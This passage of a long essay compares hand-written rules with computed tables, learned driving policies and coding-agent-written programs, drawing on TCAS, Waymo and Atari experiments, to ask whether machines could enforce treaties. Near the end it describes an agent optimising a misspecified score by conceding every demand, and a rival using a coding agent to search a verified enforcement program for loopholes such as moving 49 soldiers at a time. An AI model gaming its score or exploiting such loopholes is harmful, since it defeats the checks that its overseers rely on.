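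With that many assertions, nobody could keep the whole of Cyc consistent, so Lenat's team divided it into contexts called microtheories, which only had to be consistent internally. One microtheory could include the assertion that vampires do not exist, and another that Dracula is a vampire. This modular design creates a new task, because the program has to determine which contexts apply to a question. For a battlefield robot, most of the problem would be deciding whether the context is "surrender" or "ambush".

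Lenat's company, Cycorp, earned money from the system. The Cleveland Clinic used it to help medical researchers find suitable groups of patients in its records, and American government agencies paid for work on military and intelligence problems. The company also built a mathematics tutoring program in which children learn by teaching a simulated pupil.

Critics such as the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos regard Cyc as a failure because it always needed more knowledge and could not learn enough for itself. Lenat disagreed, and in 2023 he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning, could make language models more trustworthy. Cyc clearly failed in its original goal, which was to store enough common sense for a machine to go on learning mostly by itself. It survived for decades as a business, so its customers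 must have found parts of it worth paying for. But they wanted help with particular tasks, so their payments are not evidence that anyone can write down enough knowledge for an open environment.

### Why the market for expert systems shrank

XCON's success persuaded many companies to try expert systems. According to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that companies could judge the technology by. It was a poor guide to the results they could expect, since few had a task as valuable and well defined as Digital's, or a university to help them through the first year.

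Demonstrations could not reveal the upkeep either. Software Memories' *AI memories*, a personal recollection of the industry, says that the expert-system seller Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a wine adviser with about 40 rules. Forty rules form 780 pairs of rules, while XCON's 6,200 formed more than 19 million. *AI memories* also mentions a United Airlines speaker who claimed in 1984 that a pricing system the airline had built itself was bringing in over $100 million a year. Some of the audience took him seriously, but the author assumed he had misspoken.

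By the end of the 1980s, many sellers of expert systems had failed or moved into other work, partly for reasons unrelated to maintaining rules. Many of the systems ran on expensive computers built specially for the programming language Lisp, and the market for these machines collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers caught up. The technology also did less than some buyers hoped. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) explains that programs which reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems, so usable programs mostly relied on ready-made tactics.

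The best evidence on the role of upkeep comes from Grandon Gill's *Early Expert Systems* (1995), which followed up commercial systems from the first wave. About a third were still in active use, and most of the rest had fallen into disuse within about five years. Gill found that this was generally because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or the move from development to maintenance had gone wrong, rather than because they had performed badly or cost too much.

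Two of these reasons, losing the developers and mishandling the move to maintenance, are problems of upkeep. Both concern people more than hours of work, which agrees with Polit's account of the difficult year after XCON's delivery. A company could employ nine engineers and still be unable to maintain its rule base if the three who understood it resigned.

The use of written rules also declined less than the market did, because companies kept using them in ordinary software for insurance, credit and taxes without calling it artificial intelligence.

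### How tax software has lasted

Programs that prepare American income tax returns have been on sale since the 1980s, and they need constant changes. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the American tax agency, counted about 4,680 changes to the tax code between 2001 and 2012, more than one a day. These programs have lasted partly because the agency that administers the rules also publishes them, so the maintainers do not have to work out the rules from experts' reactions. Each year the agency issues new forms and instructions, the checks it will apply to electronic returns, and test cases that software companies must pass.

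A tax program also has a closed vocabulary, made up of the labelled boxes on a return, most of which contain numbers. It may be hard to decide whether a spare bedroom counts as an office, but the program can leave that to the user, and an official can correct a wrong answer months later. A robot facing a man with a radio in his raised hand has to decide by itself whether he is surrendering, and nobody can correct a fatal mistake.

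Finally, millions of people pay for the same rules. If upkeep cost $40 million a year and a program had 10 million customers, each would pay $4. Legal rule systems with fewer users have done much worse. Bench-Capon and Coenen observe in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) that laws change at irregular and unpredictable intervals, and that the resulting problems limited the use of such systems.

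A set of rules can become harder to maintain as it ages. The French tax authority calculates income tax with rules written in a programming language it designed in 1990. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021), Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko report that staff who understood the system had left, and that programmers were using improvised workarounds to add new laws. The researchers built modern tools to process the old rules, so France could update its system without having to rewrite decades of work.

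Unlike a tax authority, two rival states would also each have to inspect the other's machine again after every update. At 4,000 changes a year, that means 16 each working day, and any of them could hide a loophole or reveal a secret. The states could save up their changes and exchange them once a year, but then thousands of rules would be out of date by the time of the exchange. They would also have to switch to the new version at the same moment. If their machines cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, a routine repair on one side would end the treaty.

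## Alternatives to writing every rule by hand

XCON saved Digital far more than its upkeep cost, but a machine that kept the peace would need rules for a much more open environment. Engineers in other fields have had the same difficulty, and many no longer write every rule themselves. Some compute a machine's behaviour from a model of the world. Others train the machine on data, or give the programming to a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs programs with little human help.

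| Method | What people still supply | What others can inspect | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute behaviour from a model | A model of how things move and a cost for each outcome | The model, the costs and the resulting decisions | When somebody behaves in a way the model leaves out |
| Learn behaviour from data | Examples or a score, and tests of the result | The data and the test results, but hardly the network itself | In situations that are rare in the data |
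| Have a coding agent write the rules | A task, a place to try things out and usually a score | The program and the history of its changes | Where trials are impossible or the score omits something important |

### Two aircraft that agree on who climbs

After several mid-air collisions, American engineers developed TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which all large passenger and cargo aircraft must now carry. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it works:

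1. The unit sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate where they are.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines to find out how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both numbers are small, it alerts the pilots.
3. It compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity. It chooses the direction that leaves more distance between the aircraft.
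4. It chooses the gentlest climb or descent that leaves enough distance.
5. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 30 seconds from colliding and both crews respond as the unit assumes. At 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft changes height by about 590 feet before they meet. If one climbs and the other descends, they pass nearly 1,200 feet apart, but if both climb, they still collide.

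Collision-avoidance units on two aircraft can reach an agreement in seconds, with no court to enforce it. There are two good equilibria, since either aircraft can climb while the other descends, and both crews want to end up in one of them. If the two units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This arbitrary rule works because neither crew minds who climbs. In the dispute over a territory worth 100, the states would have reason to fight over a rule that gave 75 to the state with the lower number.

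### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigators' report (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004), TCAS ordered the Boeing's crew to descend at 21:34:56, and within two seconds they switched off the autopilot and began to do so.

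The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, an air traffic controller had told them to descend quickly, and they were already doing so when TCAS ordered them to climb. They kept descending, and seven seconds later the controller repeated his instruction. They also ignored a later TCAS order to climb faster. At 21:35:32 the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

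The two TCAS units had coordinated a good solution, but it failed because one crew followed the controller, who did not know about it. The BFU found that the controller had noticed the danger too late, and that his employer had for years tolerated the practice of leaving one controller on duty during quiet nights. It also found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' view that the system's design requires crews to follow its orders. International rules now make this requirement explicit.

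Treaty machines could fail in the same way. Suppose two machines agree that both armies will withdraw from a valley, but a general on one side orders his troops to stay. The other side's machine assumes the agreement holds, so it withdraws its troops and leaves the valley undefended.

The Boeing's unit could still have prevented the collision by reversing its order once the Tupolev failed to climb, but its rules did not allow that reversal. Engineers later added a modification for this situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that such repairs are not enough, because the rules assume that pilots respond in one way and radar records show that they often do not.

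TCAS was also hard to repair. The magazine Aerospace America describes its software as a long series of "if-then" statements. One specialist told the Flight Safety Foundation that only "a small set of people" really understood its logic, and that any improvement depended on them. Digital had much the same difficulty with XCON, although TCAS has a far narrower job.

### A table computed from a model

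The replacement, ACAS X, chooses its orders by calculation instead of hand-written rules. Its designers model how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, with a probability for each response. They also assign a penalty to each bad outcome, large for a near collision and small for an unnecessary alert. A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation the model can represent, working backwards from the moment of possible collision.

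Suppose a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 10. One step before they would meet, the aircraft are at the same height.

- Without an alert, they have an 80 per cent chance of colliding, so the expected cost is 800.
- With an alert, there is a 10 per cent chance that the pilot does not respond and they collide, so the expected cost is 10 + 100 = 110. The computer chooses the alert.
- If they are already at different heights, the chance of a collision without an alert is only 0.5 per cent. That costs 5, which is less than the alert, so the computer chooses to do nothing.

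The computer now goes back one more step, again with the aircraft at the same height. If it waits, they have an 80 per cent chance of staying level, so the expected cost is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 5 = 89. If it gives an alert at once, the expected cost is 10 + 0.1 × 110 + 0.9 × 5 = 25.5. It therefore gives the alert early. If a collision cost only 40, the expected cost would be about 11.2 for waiting and 11.6 for an alert, and the computer would wait.

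The real model needs as many as 10 million states. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, an ordinary desktop computer could calculate the whole table, which took up about 300 megabytes, in about 10 minutes. In flight, the system estimates once a second where the aircraft probably are and looks up the best action. To change its behaviour, engineers calculate a new table and load it without changing the code. The Flight Safety Foundation's specialist compared this to tuning a radio with three knobs.

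People still have to choose those settings. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the designers first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then had to tune it to make it acceptable in operation. The first settings had left out some of what people wanted, just as the government forgot to tell its negotiating machine about water.

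The model's assumptions about people also matter. In an early version, every simulated pilot responded to every alert the same way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warned that flying could become less safe if real pilots responded differently, and they changed the model so that pilots' responses vary. This is a better repair than adding a rule for a crew that descends when it should climb, because the computer recalculates every decision under the new assumption.

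### What proof found in the table

Anybody can look up what a table with millions of entries recommends in a given state, but the table doesn't include the reasons. In a simplified version, for example, the best action with less than 5 seconds to a collision is to give no alert. A reader would have to work out the reason, which is presumably that the pilot could not respond in time. Kochenderfer (2010) identified certification as a particular concern if airlines used computed logic directly instead of as an aid to engineers writing rules.

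Mathematicians and computer scientists have since used proofs to check such tables. In one project, they worked out the conditions under which an order to climb or descend is guaranteed to keep two aircraft apart, then compared these with the recommendations in a development version of ACAS X. They found situations where following the table would not guarantee safety, which the designers could investigate before any airline used the system.

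The proof assumes that the pilot responds within a fixed delay and with at least a fixed acceleration. The Tupolev's crew did neither, so a proof of this kind would not have applied to them.

A version for drones had a table of more than two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and together they took up less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks satisfied several safety requirements and found an input for which one network violated another requirement. So people can sometimes prove that a learned policy meets a safety requirement. These networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. A camera image has millions, and nobody can describe a surrendering soldier in terms of individual pixels.

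ACAS X also treats the other aircraft's movements as random, which is sensible when both crews want to avoid a collision. But a hostile pilot with a copy of the table could look up how his opponent would react to each manoeuvre and use this to drive the opponent off course. To handle such a pilot, the designers would have to include his strategy in the model, and his strategy would depend on the table.

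### Learning to drive from examples

Driving software has moved from written rules towards learned policies. Engineers first trained networks to recognise cars and pedestrians, but wrote the code for responding to them by hand. In early 2024 Tesla announced that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software for city streets. Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides without one.

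Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, also relies heavily on trained networks, but its system keeps more structure that engineers can inspect. The company said in December 2025 that its networks produce explicit information about objects and lanes, and that a separate layer checks each planned path before the car follows it. This check could use a rule such as the safe-distance formula.

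Waymo's record suggests that this combination can work in an open environment. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver. By Waymo's own calculation, they had been in 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same roads. However, that distance is less than half a per cent of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought a full statistical demonstration would take.

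But Waymo's cars have failed in situations any driver could describe. In 2025 they repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal, and Waymo recalled its software in December. An editor can fix an error about school buses in a driver's manual by correcting the page, but an engineer who wants a network to behave differently has to change its training or the checks around it, then test whether the behaviour has changed.

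Later that month a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm the decision, and during the power cut there were so many requests at once that some cars blocked the road while they waited. Waymo had foreseen that a car might meet a dark traffic light, but not what would happen when hundreds of cars with the same program did so at the same time.

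An army would have much less data to learn from. Waymo can collect data from millions of ordinary encounters at junctions, where most drivers are trying to avoid an accident. No state has records of a thousand nuclear crises, and the few crises on record involved leaders, weapons and alliances that no longer exist.

### When simple rules beat trained planners

Driving software that learns from data has not always outperformed written rules. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues tested several planners, which choose a car's path once other software has located everything around it. They used nuPlan, a benchmark built from more than 1,000 hours of human driving in four cities.

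Their rule-based planner started from the centre of the lane. It combined five speeds with three positions across the lane to make 15 possible paths, simulated each one, and chose the one that scored best for safety, progress and comfort. The researchers gave each planner two scores, both out of 100.

| Planner | How closely it predicts the human driver's path | How well it drives in simulation among cars that react |
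|---|---|---|
| A car-following rule published in 2000 | 38 | 77 |
| The learned planner that drove best among earlier ones | 64 | 72 |
| The new rule-based planner | 42 | 92 |
| The new planner combined with a small learned network | 84 | 92 |

The rule-based planner was poor at predicting what a human would do but very good at driving. A planner that copies people can match their path closely for a moment, then make a small error that puts the car in a position that isn't in the recordings. It has no example to copy there, so the errors grow. Someone who chose a negotiating machine by how well it imitated past diplomats could likewise end up with one that negotiates badly.

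In 2024 a learned planner called PLUTO slightly beat this result, although it also used a rule-based check on its final choice. Researchers at Apple then trained driving software without any human driving data, entirely by having simulated cars drive among copies of themselves for 1.6 billion kilometres. In 2025 they reported that it matched or beat the best specialised systems on nuPlan and two other benchmarks.

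The test had also favoured simple rules, because much of it consisted of ordinary driving. When other researchers added rarer situations in 2024, such as an obstacle that forces the car out of its lane, the rule-based planner did far worse. All 15 of its paths followed the same lane, so it could not steer around the obstacle. Simple rules can beat learning when there are few important choices and somebody has listed them, but that success is little evidence of how the rules will perform when a situation needs a choice that isn't on the list.

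### Rules that a coding agent maintains

A coding agent may preserve the readability of written rules without the human labour. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Jiayi Weng (2026; not the Weng who interviewed Arkin) argues that many hand-written rules people had thought useless "were simply too expensive to maintain". People who maintained such rules would fix one case, break another, and end up afraid to delete anything. An agent can read a record of a failure, change the program, rerun old tests and repeat the process.

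Weng tried this with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the model GPT-5.4. He did not let it train a neural network. One task was Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks.

| Version | Score | What the agent changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early program | 99 | It predicted where the ball would land |
| Next main version | 387 | It returned the ball reliably, but the ball then repeated the same path without hitting bricks |
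| With a loop breaker | 507 | After a long time without points, it hit the ball slightly off target |
| With a rule for fast, low balls | 839 | It stopped the paddle from moving too far ahead |
| Final version | 864, the maximum | It reduced the deliberate offset late in the game and corrected for a small delay |

The jump from 387 to 507 is the most interesting. Codex examined a video and the last few dozen moves and found that the paddle's accuracy was no longer the problem, whereas a person might have kept improving it.

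In another task, Codex wrote a program to make a simulated four-legged robot, called Ant, run. A rhythmic gait scored about 2,300, and further tuning raised this to about 3,200. A later version simulated dozens of small corrections at each step and chose the best, which raised the score above 6,000, within the usual range for learned policies. This required an accurate model of the robot's physics, which engineers had already written.

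In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with few rewards, one run scored 400 points, but its program only followed a fixed route of 86 moves without reacting to what happened, like a battle plan that assumes the enemy will do nothing unexpected. Weng also says that he cannot imagine an agent writing ordinary code that recognises the objects in photographs without a neural network. This matters for the surrender rule, which depends on that kind of recognition.

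To see whether the successes were typical, Weng ran the agent on 57 Atari games without human help. After nearly 10 million steps, the programs that worked from screen images had a median score of 0.81, where 1 is a human reference score. Two standard versions of a learning method scored 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps. The agent learned faster at first, but this comparison leaves out the computing power it used to read records and write code. Codex also wrote the experiment reports.

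These experiments support the claim that an agent can write and repair rules very quickly. They do not measure how much work it takes to maintain a program for ten years while products, laws or enemies change. Weng warns that a system that only adds rules will eventually become too tangled even for an agent, so it must also simplify them. He also recommends keeping old successes as tests. The people who maintained XCON would probably find this the most familiar part of upkeep.

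### Most revisions are not improvements

In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program for each of six Atari games, play one round, and revise the program after seeing the result. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, one program moved its paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The model changed the target to where the ball would be five moments later and made the paddle respond to smaller gaps between itself and the target. In the next round the score rose from −8 to +18.

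But in 72 per cent of 360 rounds, the program scored below the best one the model had already found, and in 28 per cent it scored over a quarter less than in the previous round. None of the programs crashed, so the lower scores came from worse play. The method succeeds because it keeps the best program so far, which it can identify only because every round ends with a score.

In the invented budget for a treaty machine, 4,000 rules changed each year and about 150 were out of date on average. If an agent made each repair within an hour of the change, that average would fall below one. If a person then spent half an hour reviewing each repair, the work would fall from 16,000 hours a year to 2,000, or from nine full-time engineers to just over one. But the reviewer would have to recognise harmful revisions without a score, and some of those revisions would look like improvements.

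Ahmed and colleagues also tested the program for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes, after altering the game's physics in eight ways. Some changes made no difference, and others required only adjusting the numbers in the program. When they reversed gravity, no adjustment helped, because the program needed a different structure. The Patriot batteries in Iraq may have had a similar problem, since a tighter speed limit in their rules would not have accounted for the fact that nearly every aircraft in the sky was friendly.

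### When the agent can read how the world works

More recent models do better. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various simulated worlds, which showed exactly how each world responded to an action and what earned points. The agent then wrote a program to act in that world and improved it using test runs or recorded data. The finished program ran without the agent's help.

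In tasks that allowed test runs, these programs beat the corresponding model-free methods in 15 of 16 cases. Model-free methods learn by trial and error without building a model of the world. The programs often needed far less practice. In a puzzle about finding a key and opening a door, the program reached the target after about 1,800 steps, while the most successful learning method needed 400,000. When the programs could use only recorded data, their results depended heavily on the task.

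| Tasks | Programs written by the agent | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Four small StarCraft battles, with test runs | 96% won | 43% won |
| Four navigation puzzles, with test runs | 100% solved | 28.5% solved |
| Nine walking and running tasks, recorded data only | Average score 59.9 | 80.6 for the best method |
| Six tasks with a robot hand, recorded data only | Average score 17.4 | 34.8 for the best method |

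The programs did worst at tasks that require fine control of a body, like the balancing that Polanyi's cyclists could not learn from a formula.

The rules for StarCraft, a war game, show how readable such a program can be. One type of soldier retreats if an enemy swordsman comes within 2.8 units, or within 5.7 units if the soldier has just fired. Another type attacks whichever enemy gunner is close and weakened, so several tend to choose the same target. An officer could read these rules and argue with them, which nobody could do with the numbers in a neural network. But the rules are for winning a battle, because the score rewarded that.

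The programs were also fragile. In a battle of eight soldiers against nine, the program won 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reduced how far each soldier could see, its win rate fell to 4 per cent. The agent revised the program once by rereading the source code, without running a test, and the new version won 2 per cent of the time. A program adapted in the same way for a battle of 27 against 30 never won.

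Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent without the source code. When the agent could still make test runs, losing the code made little difference. It scored higher with the code in eight of the 16 tasks, lower in three, and the same in five. The code mattered more when the agent had only recordings. In a simulated kitchen with few recordings of a complete success, programs written with the code finished all four chores 92 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for programs written without it. With recordings of complete successes, the figures were 63 and 41 per cent.

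An agent can often manage with either the source code or the chance to experiment. It struggles when it has neither and the recordings contain few examples of success. A historian's archive of failed negotiations is much closer to this case than to a StarCraft battle.

### Building blocks that people supply

Other experiments separate what the agent contributes from what its programmers gave it. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for robot arms to do tasks such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. In the easiest version, the models could use commands people had already written that combined many steps, such as finding an object and picking it up. In the hardest, they had only the basic functions behind those commands, such as one that outlines an object in an image and one that calculates the robot's joint angles.

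Average success fell steadily as the researchers removed the ready-made commands. With only the basic functions and one attempt, no model matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. The comparison somewhat favoured the experts, who could test and correct their programs beforehand. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

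When the models could see the results and try again, they recovered much of the loss. A system that also saved useful pieces of code from earlier successes matched or beat the experts in four of seven tasks. The model did worse when it received camera images after each attempt than when it received text alone. It did better when another model first described the changes in words.

Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, found that newer agents depend much less on ready-made parts. They gave agents only a task description, a simulator to experiment in and a budget of 20 dollars for each program, without source code or special commands. On 16 tasks, programs written by GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for hand-designed planners. But on one task, sweeping up many small objects, the GPT-6 Astra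 programs succeeded only 3 per cent of the time.

The results of Merler and colleagues are a strong reason not to treat the failures in CaP-X as permanent. However, their simulator told each program the exact position, shape and speed of every object, so the programs did not have to perceive these things themselves. On a battlefield, a program would need commands that recognize when a man is surrendering or a convoy is a rescue party. Nobody has written those commands, and an agent cannot discover them by experimenting in a simulator where a programmer has already decided who is surrendering.

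### What diplomacy does not offer

All these agents could read the source code, repeat trials easily or see a clear score, and most had more than one of these advantages. A government cannot inspect a rival cabinet's decision-making the way a program can read code, or repeat a war to find out which ultimatum works. An agent could practise in simulated crises as often as needed, but its rival there is often a language model whose choices change with the wording of the scenario. The agent could become very good at beating that model without learning much about a real government.

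A score is the hardest of these to supply. Territory is easy to measure, so an agent scored on it could improve quickly, but it would be getting better at conquest. Peace is much harder to measure. If a government rewarded its agent for every year without war, the agent might give in to every demand.

Some parts of the problem have clear answers. Engineers could use an agent to keep a patrol ship's distance rules up to date, translate treaty amendments into code, or search for pairs of rules that conflict. They can run trials of these jobs in simulators, and people can check the results. This could spare people much of the upkeep without asking the agent to decide what a fair peace would be.

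The same tools also create a risk for governments that let their rivals inspect their machines. Suppose B gives A the program that enforces B's side of a treaty, so that A can verify it. A can give this program to its own coding agent and ask it to find the largest military advantage A can gain without triggering a response. The agent has the source code, as many trials as it needs and a clear score, the conditions in which agents do best. It might find, for example, that B's program ignores any troop movement smaller than 50 soldiers, and recommend moving 49 at a time. B could find and fix many loopholes by running the same search before handing the program over, but if A had the better agent, A would probably find some that B had missed.
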